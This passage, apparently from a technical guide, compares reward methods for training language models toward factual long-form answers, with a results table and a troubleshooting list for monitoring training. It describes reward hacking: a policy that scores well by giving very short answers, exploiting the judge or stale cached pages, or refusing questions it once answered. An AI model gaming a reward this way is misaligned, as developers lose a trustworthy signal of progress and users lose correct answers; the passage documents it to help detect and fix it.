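FAITH had the highest share of supported claims because it had learned to answer in a few words. FactGRPO's small gain in F1 was statistically significant, but not when the researchers raised the number of claims expected in a full biography from 20 to 23. They did only one training run per method, with less computing power than the original papers used, so larger gains remain possible.

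The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of method did. When the researchers checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long biographies, and the ranking of the methods changed.

Two people who agreed with each other checked 300 claims and confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A policy trained on such labels would lose reward for many claims that the evidence supports.

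In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* reran Binary RAR and used it and the VeriScore reward as baselines for a new method, CASS. CASS uses evidence to prepare training examples rather than to compute rewards. A program checks each step of a model's reasoning against search results, and GPT-5 removes anything in the answer that depends on an unreliable step. The model then trains on the labelled reasoning and the corrected answers. The table gives average F1 scores, as percentages, on five sets of prompts that call for long answers.

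| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | CASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 63.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 69.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 73.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 71.79 |

Neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models, although Binary RAR had greatly reduced the share of wrong claims from both in the original paper. The new measure also takes the number of supported claims into account, which probably doesn't explain the different results. With the average claim counts from the original biographies, and 20 as the expected number of correct claims, F1 would have risen from about 0.35 to 0.51, but in the rerun Qwen3-8B's biography score rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. Different prompts, training settings or evidence could be the cause.

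Both rewards helped Llama and, to a lesser extent, the largest Qwen model. The two rewards differed little in accuracy, so the rerun does not support a general preference for Binary RAR's all-or-nothing rule on that basis. CASS did best on every model, but its designers also ran the baselines, and nobody else seems to have tested it.

On current evidence, a grounded reward can reduce false claims, but its success on one model only weakly predicts its effect on another, so a developer should run a short trial on the model they intend to train.

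### What to watch during training

Reward can rise because the policy is improving or because it is exploiting the judge. Regularly testing checkpoints on held-out prompts can help developers distinguish the two. The tests should use a different judge and a fresh search, so that the policy cannot score well just by adapting to the training judge or its cached pages.

| What changes | Possible cause | What to try |
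|---|---|---|
| Answers get shorter and contain fewer correct claims | The drift penalty is too weak | Increase β or stop earlier |
| Supported claims increase but answers become less relevant | The reward gives credit for any true statement | Check relevance before giving credit |
| The policy declines questions it used to answer correctly | A refusal earns as much as a correct answer | Reduce the reward for refusals |
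| The training reward rises but the separate judge sees no gain | The policy is exploiting the judge or gaps in the cached pages | Read the highest-scoring answers and add evidence |
| Answers on one subject switch to an older rule | The saved pages are out of date | Replace the pages and return to an earlier version of the policy |

Developers can also use the advantages to find bad pages. An answer gets the largest positive advantage when it is the only one in its group of eight to pass, so these answers are a good place to start a manual review. Developers should also look at questions where the policy now gives a different answer from the starting model's usual one. If the new answer is wrong, the saved evidence for that question is the first thing to check. Replacing a bad page corrects future rewards but does not undo what the policy has already learned from the old ones.
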